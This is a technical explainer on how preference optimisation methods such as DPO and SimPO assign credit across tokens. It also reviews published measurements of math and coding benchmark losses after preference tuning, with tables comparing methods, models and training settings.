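# Loss of reasoning and coding ability after preference optimisation, and token-level credit assignment

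## Preference optimisation and the credit assignment problem

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses, one better and one worse, so that it favours the better one. Developers apply it late in training, once the model can already predict text and follow instructions, mostly to make its answers more helpful, safer or better written. It can also lower the model's scores in mathematics and programming. One proposed explanation concerns credit assignment, the reinforcement learning problem of working out which actions in a long series contributed to its success or failure. The usual preference losses apply a single label to a whole response, even though a wrong solution to a mathematics problem often contains much correct work.

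### Tokens, probabilities and supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The generating program picks one, appends it and repeats. Write $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The probability of the whole response is then a product:

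$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Such products are tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (about −21 here). Preference losses are computed from that sum, so they affect a response only through its individual tokens.

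*A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the two training stages that come before preference optimisation. Pre-training maximises the log-probability of each next token over a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) maximises the same quantity over example responses to prompts, so that the model imitates them. Preference optimisation usually starts from the resulting SFT checkpoint. The SFT data contains no responses marked as bad.

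### From human feedback to the DPO loss

Preference pairs supply the missing negative examples. The older way of using them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe in three phases. SFT is the first. In the second, the SFT checkpoint produces two responses to the same prompt and a human labeller picks one. This gives a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give each response a score $r(x, y)$. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a labeller prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the third phase, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to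 maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own responses. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT checkpoint. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement.

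This pipeline is expensive, since it keeps several models in memory and samples new text throughout. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, works through the algebra line by line. It begins from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. The normalising term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives

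$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute directly. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. Putting the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the labellers' choices yields the DPO loss:

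$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big) \Big]$$

The average now runs over a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small.

### Implicit reward, margin and beta

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$. The two models are identical when training starts, so all implicit rewards and margins are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the margin grows.

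The reference model acts as a baseline. Long or unusual responses have low probability under any model, and dividing by the reference probability removes this effect, leaving only the change since training began. The loss depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Implicit rewards of +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one give a margin of 3, and so do −2 and −5. The loss is therefore the same in both cases, even though the chosen response has become less likely in the second.

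The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from the reference before the loss flattens out. For $\sigma(\text{margin})$ to reach 0.95, the margin must be about 2.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the difference between the two log-ratios must then be about 29, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must rise by a factor of roughly six trillion relative to the reference. With $\beta = 0.5$, their setting for summarisation, a factor of about 360 is enough.

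A factor of six trillion sounds violent until one spreads it over tokens. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum, so is the log-ratio:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

For two responses of 300 tokens each, changing the probability of every token by about 5% would be enough, as would a very large change in a handful of tokens. The loss depends only on the total for each response, so the training process determines how the change is divided among the tokens.

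Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, read each term of the sum as a reward for one token. They proved that, for any reward function defined on tokens, some model has per-token log-ratios that produce the same preferences between responses. The form of the loss therefore does not prevent a DPO model from learning which tokens matter. The theorem shows what the loss can represent, but it does not guarantee that training on a limited number of pairs will divide credit among tokens correctly. Rafailov and colleagues note that the accuracy of the learned credit depends on the data.

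Most later preference losses still give each response a single score. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), for example, drops the reference model and scores each response by its log-probability divided by its length.

### One wrong solution, three levels of signal

Suppose Mara buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 18, finds 6 more in a drawer and divides all her pens equally between two cups. Each cup gets 24 pens. A model asked for this number writes a four-step solution that arrives at 23, and the solution becomes the rejected response in a preference pair.

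| Step | Sequence-level signal | Step-level signal | Token-level signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 5 × 12 = 60 | blame | praise | close to zero |
| 2. 60 − 18 = 42 | blame | praise | close to zero |
| 3. 42 + 6 = 46 | blame | blame | blame on "46" only |
| 4. 46 ÷ 2 = 23 | blame | depends on the labelling rule | close to zero |

A sequence-level signal gives the whole response one value, so it penalises the two correct steps along with the mistake. A step-level signal gives each step its own value. This separates steps 1 and 2 from step 3, but step 4 is hard to label because its arithmetic is correct but uses a wrong number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) avoided this difficulty by labelling solutions only up to the first incorrect step.

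One common way to score single tokens is with a value function. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a partial solution as the reward the model can expect if it continues from there, which in mathematics is the probability of a correct final answer. A token's credit is the change in value it causes. Suppose the model would succeed nine times in ten after writing "42 + 6 =" but only once in twenty after adding "46". The token "46" then gets a credit of −0.85. The tokens of step 4 get a credit close to zero, because the value had already dropped before they were written.

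Conversely, uniform credit for a correct outcome can reward mistakes along with their corrections. Manvi and colleagues illustrate their method with a response in which the model makes a mistake, corrects it and ends with the right answer.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines a step's credit as the expected final reward if the step stays as it is, minus the expected reward if some alternative replaces it, given the same preceding text and a stated way of continuing. In the pens example, a model that habitually checks its sums would often recover from "46", so the slip would lower its expected reward less. Two methods can therefore assign different credit to the same token without either being wrong. According to Zhang, most methods report a prediction of this quantity or a proxy for it, because measuring it directly requires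 restoring the exact state before the step and running both branches.

Longer responses make credit assignment harder. According to Zhang, a response to a grade-school problem is around 500 tokens long, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averages about 23,000 tokens on a hard competition problem. The labels that Lightman and colleagues collected give some idea of how much of a typical wrong solution is correct. In the main phase of their work, only 13% of the solutions ended in a correct answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct. The 74% somewhat overstates how much of the solutions was correct, because labelling stopped at the first error.

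### Outcome rewards and process rewards

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, which provides a source of training signal other than preference labels. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a verifiable reward when a checker or a set of tests computes it without human or model judgement. A process reward scores the intermediate steps. It may come from human labellers or from a process reward model, which is trained to predict whether each step is correct.

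Outcome rewards require checking only the final answer, so they also reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Process rewards penalise such reasoning but require labels for every step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

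The kind of reward and the level of the signal are separate choices. A value function turns an outcome reward into a signal for each token. Conversely, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores from their process reward model into a single score for ranking whole solutions.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used reinforcement learning method for such rewards. For each problem, the model samples a group of $G$ responses, and response $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Every token in that response gets the same advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)) / \mathrm{std}(r)$. If two of eight responses are correct, each token in those two gets +1.73 and each token in the other six gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. It also limits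 the size of each change and applies a KL penalty towards a reference model. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older method common in RLHF, instead trains a value function and estimates an advantage for each token (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). GRPO avoids training this second network but loses the separate estimate for each token.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of its own step and all later ones. Rewarding each step does not by itself confine the penalty for an error to the step that contains it. In the pens solution, the advantage of the tokens in step 1 would still include the bad score of step 3, though the good scores of steps 1 and 2 would offset it.

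### The tests and how they are scored

Six tests recur in this field, three of mathematics and three of programming.

| Test | Content | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems that take 2 to 8 steps | exact match of the final number |
| MATH | high-school competition problems, 5,000 in the test set | exact match of the boxed answer |
| AIME | US invitational competition, 15 problems per paper | exact match of an integer from 0 to 999 |
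| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions to complete from a description | unit tests, usually pass@1 |
| MBPP | about 1,000 basic Python tasks | unit tests, usually pass@1 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming-contest problems with release dates | hidden tests, usually pass@1 |

Exact match means that a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, judged a model by one response per problem and checked only the final answer. For MATH, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) used only the answer inside a LaTeX "boxed" command, so a correct answer outside the box counts as wrong. Its rules treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal and ignore spaces and units. Many later studies use only the 500 MATH problems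 that Lightman and colleagues set aside for testing. The two AIME exams each year have only 30 problems in total, so one problem is worth more than three percentage points, and careful studies average over many samples.

Programming benchmarks run the generated code against tests. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes all the tests for a problem, averaged over problems. If $c$ of $n$ samples pass, the estimate of pass@1 is $c/n$. Like exact match, pass@k depends only on the outcome, so a program that fails because of one wrong character scores the same as an empty file.

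In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues measured accuracies between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH, and extrapolated that reaching 40% would take a model with around $10^{35}$ parameters. Strong models have since largely solved GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP. In 2025, Wang and colleagues cited 83.9% on the 2024 AIME as an impressive score, but the leading models now come close to full marks. How hard LiveCodeBench is depends on the dates of the problems used, since testers can restrict it to problems published after a model's training data end. The older tests still distinguish between the smaller open models, of a few billion parameters, that researchers use in most preference-tuning experiments.

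## Measured losses in mathematics and code after preference tuning

Published changes in GSM8K scores after preference optimisation range from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 25. Both extremes come from small open models of 2024. Later measurements are fewer and mostly show smaller changes, and one is the opposite of a 2024 result on the same base model and data.

### The alignment tax of 2022

Concern about these losses predates DPO. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 tuned with RLHF to follow instructions. They found that labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but that its scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. They called this loss of ability in exchange for better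 behaviour an "alignment tax".

None of those tests measures mathematics or programming, though one, DROP, requires some counting and adding over a passage of text. Mixing ordinary pre-training updates into the reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss, and worked better than a stronger KL penalty. The InstructGPT result therefore shows that preference training can weaken some of a model's other abilities, but not how much it weakens multi-step reasoning.

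### Nine preference losses on GSM8K in 2024

The broadest early measurement comes from an appendix to a paper by Meng and colleagues, who mainly wanted to show that their loss, SimPO, produced better chat answers than its rivals, but also reported scores on other tests. They used two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, each from two starting points. In the "Base" settings, they fine-tuned the pre-trained model on chat dialogues and then applied a preference loss to UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions with better and worse answers, judged mainly on helpfulness. In the "Instruct" settings, they took the developer's finished chat model and sampled five answers from it for each UltraFeedback prompt. A small ranking model, PairRM, picked the best and the worst. They tuned hyperparameters separately for each method.

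The table shows GSM8K accuracy in per cent. Some of the loss functions include an anchoring term, which here is an extra SFT loss that keeps training the model to imitate the chosen response.

| Method | How it differs from DPO | Anchoring term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | | no | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
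| R-DPO | corrects for response length | no | 18.1 | 37.0 | 39.3 | 43.9 |
| SimPO | average log-probability, no reference model | no | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| IPO | pulls the margin towards a fixed target | no | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| KTO | labels single responses good or bad | no | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| CPO | no reference model | yes | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| SLiC-HF | stops pushing once the gap is wide enough | yes | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
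| ORPO | compares odds, no reference model | yes | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| RRHF | ranks average log-probabilities | yes | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |

Scores fell in 29 of the 36 combinations, and by more than five points in 15 of them. Many of the drops were small, and some of these may be noise, because a GSM8K score has a standard error of 1 to 1.5 points with 1,319 test problems. The largest absolute drops were on Llama-3-Instruct, whose score fell by 19 points with DPO (about 250 fewer problems solved) and by 25 points with R-DPO. Mistral-Instruct, tuned on data made in the same way, lost almost nothing with DPO. On Mistral-Base, KTO raised the score by 10 points and ORPO by 14.

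The damage was specific to mathematics. After DPO, Llama-3-Instruct scored about the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (67.1 before, 66.9 after), and gained seven points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. However, GSM8K, the mathematics test, was the only one of the six that required the model to write out a solution, so a change in how the model formats its answers would also have affected only that score.

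For the Llama models, whether a loss has an anchoring term predicts well how far scores fall. On Llama-3-Instruct, the four losses with an anchoring term lowered scores by 1 to 4 points, and the five without one lowered them by 10 to 25. The two groups do not overlap on Llama-3-Base either. Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's good results to its SFT loss. The Mistral models fit this pattern poorly. On Mistral-Base, RRHF almost eliminated arithmetic ability despite having an anchoring term, and KTO improved it without one.

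The methods that preserved arithmetic also produced less of the improvement the training was meant to achieve. AlpacaEval 2 measures the share of 805 prompts on which an AI judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. Llama-3-Instruct started at 26%. The anchored losses raised it to between 27% and 31%, and the others to between 33% and 45%. The anchored losses may have preserved arithmetic partly because they changed the model less.

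### Learning rate, labels and starting model

Users of the released SimPO models complained that they had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge. In follow-up experiments, which are more informative than the original table, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each parameter update) and tested it on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt.

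| Learning rate | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 78.5 | 26.0 |
| 0.0000004 | 77.9 | 38.8 |
| 0.0000005 | 77.0 | 44.6 |
| 0.000001 | 57.4 | 53.7 |

Halving the highest learning rate removed nearly all of the drop in score and kept two thirds of the gain in chat quality. All three runs used the same loss function and the same whole-response labels, so any effect of the sequence-level loss on the correct steps of rejected responses did little measurable harm here until the updates became large. The starting score also depends on the evaluation setup. The same model before DPO scores 68.7 with five worked examples in the prompt and 78.5 in the setup used here, a difference half as large as the drop attributed to DPO.

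Better preference labels reduced the loss for some methods. When a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, replaced PairRM as the judge of Llama-3-Instruct's responses, the GSM8K score after DPO rose from 49.8 to 54.5 and the score after KTO rose from 57.0 to 66.4, but the score after RRHF fell from 66.1 to 58.7. Even with the better labels, DPO left the model 14 points below its starting score. Adding an anchoring term to SimPO raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but cut its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4.

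Google's Gemma-2-9B-it did not show this loss. With preference data built in the same way, DPO raised its GSM8K score from 87.4 to 88.5, and SimPO kept it between 87.4 and 88.3 at every learning rate tried, including the one that had badly hurt Llama-3's performance. Both methods also greatly improved chat quality. Meng and colleagues suspect that the two families of checkpoints differ in some underlying way, but they do not explain how.

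They list four possible causes: the training data, the hyperparameters, a mismatch between the chat templates used in training and testing, and a preference loss that fails to make the chosen responses more likely. The learning-rate runs directly support hyperparameters as a cause but do not rule out the other three, since a larger learning rate would probably amplify any of them.

### The same recipe in 2026

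A more recent experiment casts some doubt on the 2024 table. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) proposed a version of DPO that adjusts beta during training. For comparison, they also ran the older losses, following the SimPO training setup of SFT on the same chat dialogues and then preference optimisation on UltraFeedback, at a learning rate of 0.0000005. One of their two models was Llama-3-8B, so that run nearly repeats the Llama-3-Base setting.

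This time DPO raised the GSM8K score from 49.2 to 55.0, whereas in 2024 it had lowered the score from 46.3 to 38.7. SimPO, which had previously lowered the score by 15 points, raised it to 52.5. On the newer Qwen3-8B, DPO raised the score from 82.2 to 84.5, and KTO raised it to 85.0.

Some losses remained. ORPO had the best GSM8K scores in both Base settings of 2024, but in these runs it lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 5 points and Qwen3-8B's by nearly 15. R-DPO lowered Llama-3-8B's score by almost 10 points and raised Qwen3-8B's by 2. The size of the loss and the ranking of the methods varied between laboratories, and between models within the same laboratory.

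Qu and colleagues also evaluated the models released with SimPO themselves and report "highly similar results". If they mean similar to the results for their own models, most of the reversal comes from how the answers were generated and scored, since the released models' weights had not changed. The 2024 losses on Llama-3-Base would then be at least partly due to how the models were tested. The remark is too brief to settle the matter.

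### Programming scores

The SimPO tables contain no programming test, and UltraFeedback is not a reasoning dataset. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) addressed both gaps in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. They built UltraInteract, a dataset of difficult mathematics, programming and logic problems, each with correct and incorrect solutions checked against known answers. They trained Eurus-7B, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, on 220,000 pairs of these solutions and 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

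DPO still lowered most of its scores. HumanEval fell from 55.5 to 50.6, a loss of eight problems, and MBPP fell from 59.1 to 52.1. On LeetCode, a set of 180 contest problems, the score fell from 20.0 to 8.3, or from 36 solved problems to 15. MATH fell from 32.6 to 28.3, a smaller drop but a statistically more reliable one, because MATH has far more problems. GSM-Plus, a harder variation on GSM8K, fell by only a point.

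Using reasoning pairs whose labels are almost certainly right therefore did not prevent the decline. The pairs alone do not explain it either. Training with KTO on the same data left HumanEval and MBPP within a point of their starting values, lowered LeetCode from 20.0 to 18.9 and raised MATH to 33.2. NCA, a method that gives each response an absolute score instead of comparing two, also improved MATH, though LeetCode fell to 14.4.

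Coding ability seems to have suffered more than mathematics in these experiments. When Yuan and colleagues repeated them on a 70B model, KTO improved scores on all five mathematics tests but lowered MBPP from 74.2 to 68.2 and LeetCode from 33.3 to 26.1. DPO failed to produce a usable 70B model because its implicit rewards fell towards minus infinity.

The one improvement under DPO was in a test where the model gets five attempts at each problem, with feedback in between. Success rose from 15.4% to 20.6% in programming and from 28.4% to 32.4% in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the preference data, which contained such multi-turn exchanges while the SFT data did not. They hypothesise that the losses are related to the falling reward of chosen solutions under DPO, because the final rewards of the three methods rank in the same order as their test scores. This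 is weak evidence because it compares only three methods.

In the most detailed recent study of code, *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) separated the training stages. They trained five models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, starting from both the pre-trained and the instruction-tuned version of each. Every model generated its own training data. For each programming task, a program that passed the tests became the chosen response and one that failed became the rejected response. Each run began with SFT on the chosen programs, followed by either DPO or BoNBoN, which combines imitation of the best of several samples with a preference loss.

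Their metrics need some unpacking. HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions measure pass@1. EvalPerf measures how many solutions reach a reference level of speed, and a further benchmark, CODAL, uses a language model to grade readability and style. Most of the headline results are relative changes, which exaggerates what happens to weak models. The worst case, a "catastrophic failure" of −40% for CodeLlama, matches a fall on HumanEval from 3.0% to 1.8%, or from five solved problems to three. The study also gives two very different success rates for instruction-tuned models on functional tasks, 51% and 15.8%. The raw pass@1 scores are a better guide, here for the instruction-tuned starts:

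| Model | HumanEval: start | after SFT | after DPO | MBPP: start | after SFT | after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.4 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 81.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.0 | 57.9 | 56.1 | 64.6 | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 39.0 | 40.9 | 37.2 | 54.8 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 66.5 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 72.0 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 74.9 |

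Only Llama-3-8B ended clearly below its starting point on HumanEval, and five of the eight problems it lost were lost during SFT, before preference optimisation began. On MBPP, DPO improved all five models relative to the SFT checkpoint. Comparing only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute the damage from SFT to preference optimisation. BoNBoN was slightly worse than DPO on HumanEval for four of the five models and equal for the fifth.

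Models trained from pre-trained checkpoints had more room to improve. Llama-3-8B's HumanEval score rose from 37.2 to 47.0 with SFT and to 53.0 with DPO. These runs were long and used a sequence-level loss, and the rejected programs presumably contained many correct lines. If penalising those lines were enough to cause a large drop in coding ability, we would expect to see it here.

### Recent models and other post-training stages

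Developers of current models rarely publish scores from before and after preference optimisation alone. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) comes fairly close, as it gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 after each of three successive stages. The first stage was reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable rewards. The second was SFT, which taught the model to answer either with or without a long chain of reasoning. The third was general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, with rewards from rules, reference answers and a reward model trained on human preferences.

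Over the last two of these stages, the model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 83.8 to 81.9 and then to 81.4, a total loss of 2.4 points. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 68.4 to 67.2 and then to 65.7, a total loss of 2.7 points. Most of the AIME loss came from the SFT round. The general reinforcement learning stage accounted for 0.5 points on AIME and 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench, and only part of the reward in that stage came from human preferences. The Qwen team guessed that training on a broader range of tasks had diluted the model's specialised skill, and accepted the trade-off.

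These figures bear on DPO only indirectly, though they are sometimes read as evidence about preference losses. The stage used no fixed preference pairs, and the model learned from its own fresh samples throughout. The figures show that ordinary SFT and mixed-reward reinforcement learning can each cause a modest decline in hard reasoning.

*RoadMapper* (2026), a study of software that drafts research plans, includes a small check of DPO itself on the same model, Qwen3-32B. The model was trained on 818 preference pairs to serve as the component that grades drafts as human experts would. Its scores then fell from 79.8 to 78.1 on GSM8K and from 88.4 to 87.8 on MATH-500, but rose from 69.6 to 71.9 on MBPP and from 83.5 to 85.5 on a LiveBench reasoning test.

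The MATH-500 score changed by three problems and the MBPP score by ten. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell either change from chance. Training was also very short, with two passes over 818 pairs in batches of 16 giving about a hundred updates, while the chat experiments used tens of thousands of pairs. *RoadMapper* shows that a short DPO run for a narrow purpose need not damage a strong reasoning model, but it doesn't show how the same model would fare under a full-length run.

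### A sweep over beta

All of these comparisons fix beta or choose it from a few values. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, instead trained three older 7B models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) separately at each of 13 values of beta between 0.0005 and 0.1. Every run made 200 updates to a small set of added parameters, using batches of four pairs.

Fourteen short test items, called probes, measured the effect. Three test logic, three test arithmetic, and the other eight cover output format, negation and resistance to false claims. A probe's score is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, so a positive score means the model favours the correct answer.

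On Mistral-7B, the average logic score was positive only at beta values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and negative elsewhere on the grid. The arithmetic score barely changed, staying between 2.3 and 2.8. On LLaMA-2-7B, the logic score was negative at every setting Pollanen examined closely, even when the learning rate varied twentyfold.

Across the 13 LLaMA-2-7B models, the final margin between chosen and rejected responses had a correlation of −0.91 with the logic score, so models with larger margins tended to do worse on the logic probes. A developer who picked the model with the largest margin would therefore pick one of the worst reasoners. On Mistral-7B, however, the correlation was +0.27. The relation depends on the model, and a large margin is at best an unreliable sign of good reasoning.

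These results rest on only three logic items. At a beta of 0.01, the Mistral average of +0.04 combines scores of −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so the model favours the wrong answer on two items and the average is positive only because of the other one. Changing the random seed also flipped the sign near the edges of the favourable band. GSM8K accuracy, a much broader measure, peaked at a beta of 0.02, where the average logic score was −0.02. Pollanen interprets this as internal damage that the benchmark does not detect, but it could equally mean that the three items measure mathematical reasoning poorly.

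Another experiment compared 200 updates at a beta of 0.01 with 200 updates at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The second schedule gave lower logic scores (−0.12 against +0.29, over five seeds), which Pollanen attributes to lasting damage from the higher beta. But the second schedule also had twice as many updates, and the experiment did not include a run of 400 updates at 0.01 to separate the two possible causes.

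Pollanen describes a larger beta as stronger alignment pressure, but in the usual reading a larger beta weakens that pressure by tying the model more closely to the reference model.

### Scores before and after training

The table gives the main results in per cent. "Own" data means responses the model generated itself. Stronger models have since replaced those in the 2024 results. The last two rows show results from Qwen3's general reinforcement learning stage, which is not preference optimisation on pairs.

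| Model | Data | Method | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | own, general instructions | DPO | GSM8K | 68.7 | 49.8 | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | own, general instructions | R-DPO | GSM8K | 68.7 | 43.9 | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | UltraFeedback | DPO | GSM8K | 46.3 | 38.7 | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | UltraFeedback | DPO | GSM8K | 49.2 | 55.0 | Qu and colleagues |
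| Mistral-7B, SFT | UltraFeedback | KTO | GSM8K | 28.1 | 38.5 | Meng and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | own, general instructions | DPO | GSM8K | 87.4 | 88.5 | Meng and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | UltraFeedback | DPO | GSM8K | 82.2 | 84.5 | Qu and colleagues |
| Eurus-7B, SFT | UltraInteract and UltraFeedback | DPO | MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Eurus-7B, SFT | UltraInteract and UltraFeedback | DPO | HumanEval | 55.5 | 50.6 | Yuan and colleagues |
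| Eurus-7B, SFT | UltraInteract and UltraFeedback | DPO | MBPP | 59.1 | 52.1 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Eurus-7B, SFT | UltraInteract and UltraFeedback | DPO | LeetCode | 20.0 | 8.3 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | own, passing and failing programs | SFT, then DPO | HumanEval | 61.0 | 56.1 | Sivapiran and Uddin |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | own, passing and failing programs | SFT, then DPO | HumanEval | 85.4 | 85.4 | Sivapiran and Uddin |
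| Qwen3-32B | 818 pairs of graded research plans | DPO | MATH-500 | 88.4 | 87.8 | *RoadMapper* |
| Qwen3-32B | 818 pairs of graded research plans | DPO | MBPP | 69.6 | 71.9 | *RoadMapper* |
| Qwen3-32B | more than 20 kinds of task | general reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | 81.9 | 81.4 | Qwen team |
| Qwen3-32B | more than 20 kinds of task | general reinforcement learning | LiveCodeBench | 67.2 | 65.7 | Qwen team |

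## The argument that sequence-level losses penalise correct steps

One explanation for these drops is poor credit assignment. A loss that penalises a whole wrong solution may also make its correct steps less likely. Step-DPO, a 2024 method that trains on pairs of single steps, popularised this argument. *InT* (2026) makes the same argument about reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, where a mistake can make the correct steps before it less likely. Whether the argument holds depends on how a sequence-level loss affects each token.

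### The gradient, token by token

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss. Write $m$ for the margin, so that the DPO loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to the gradient, and the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens. The direction of the update is therefore

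$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

Each term in the first sum makes one token of the chosen response more likely, and each term in the second makes one token of the rejected response less likely. All these terms have the same coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, which depends on the pair but not on the token. The margin is zero when training starts, and *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes that every pair then has the weight $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. With a beta of 0.1, the initial coefficient is 0.05. It shrinks as the margin grows, to about 0.005 at a margin of 2.9, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly has little further effect.

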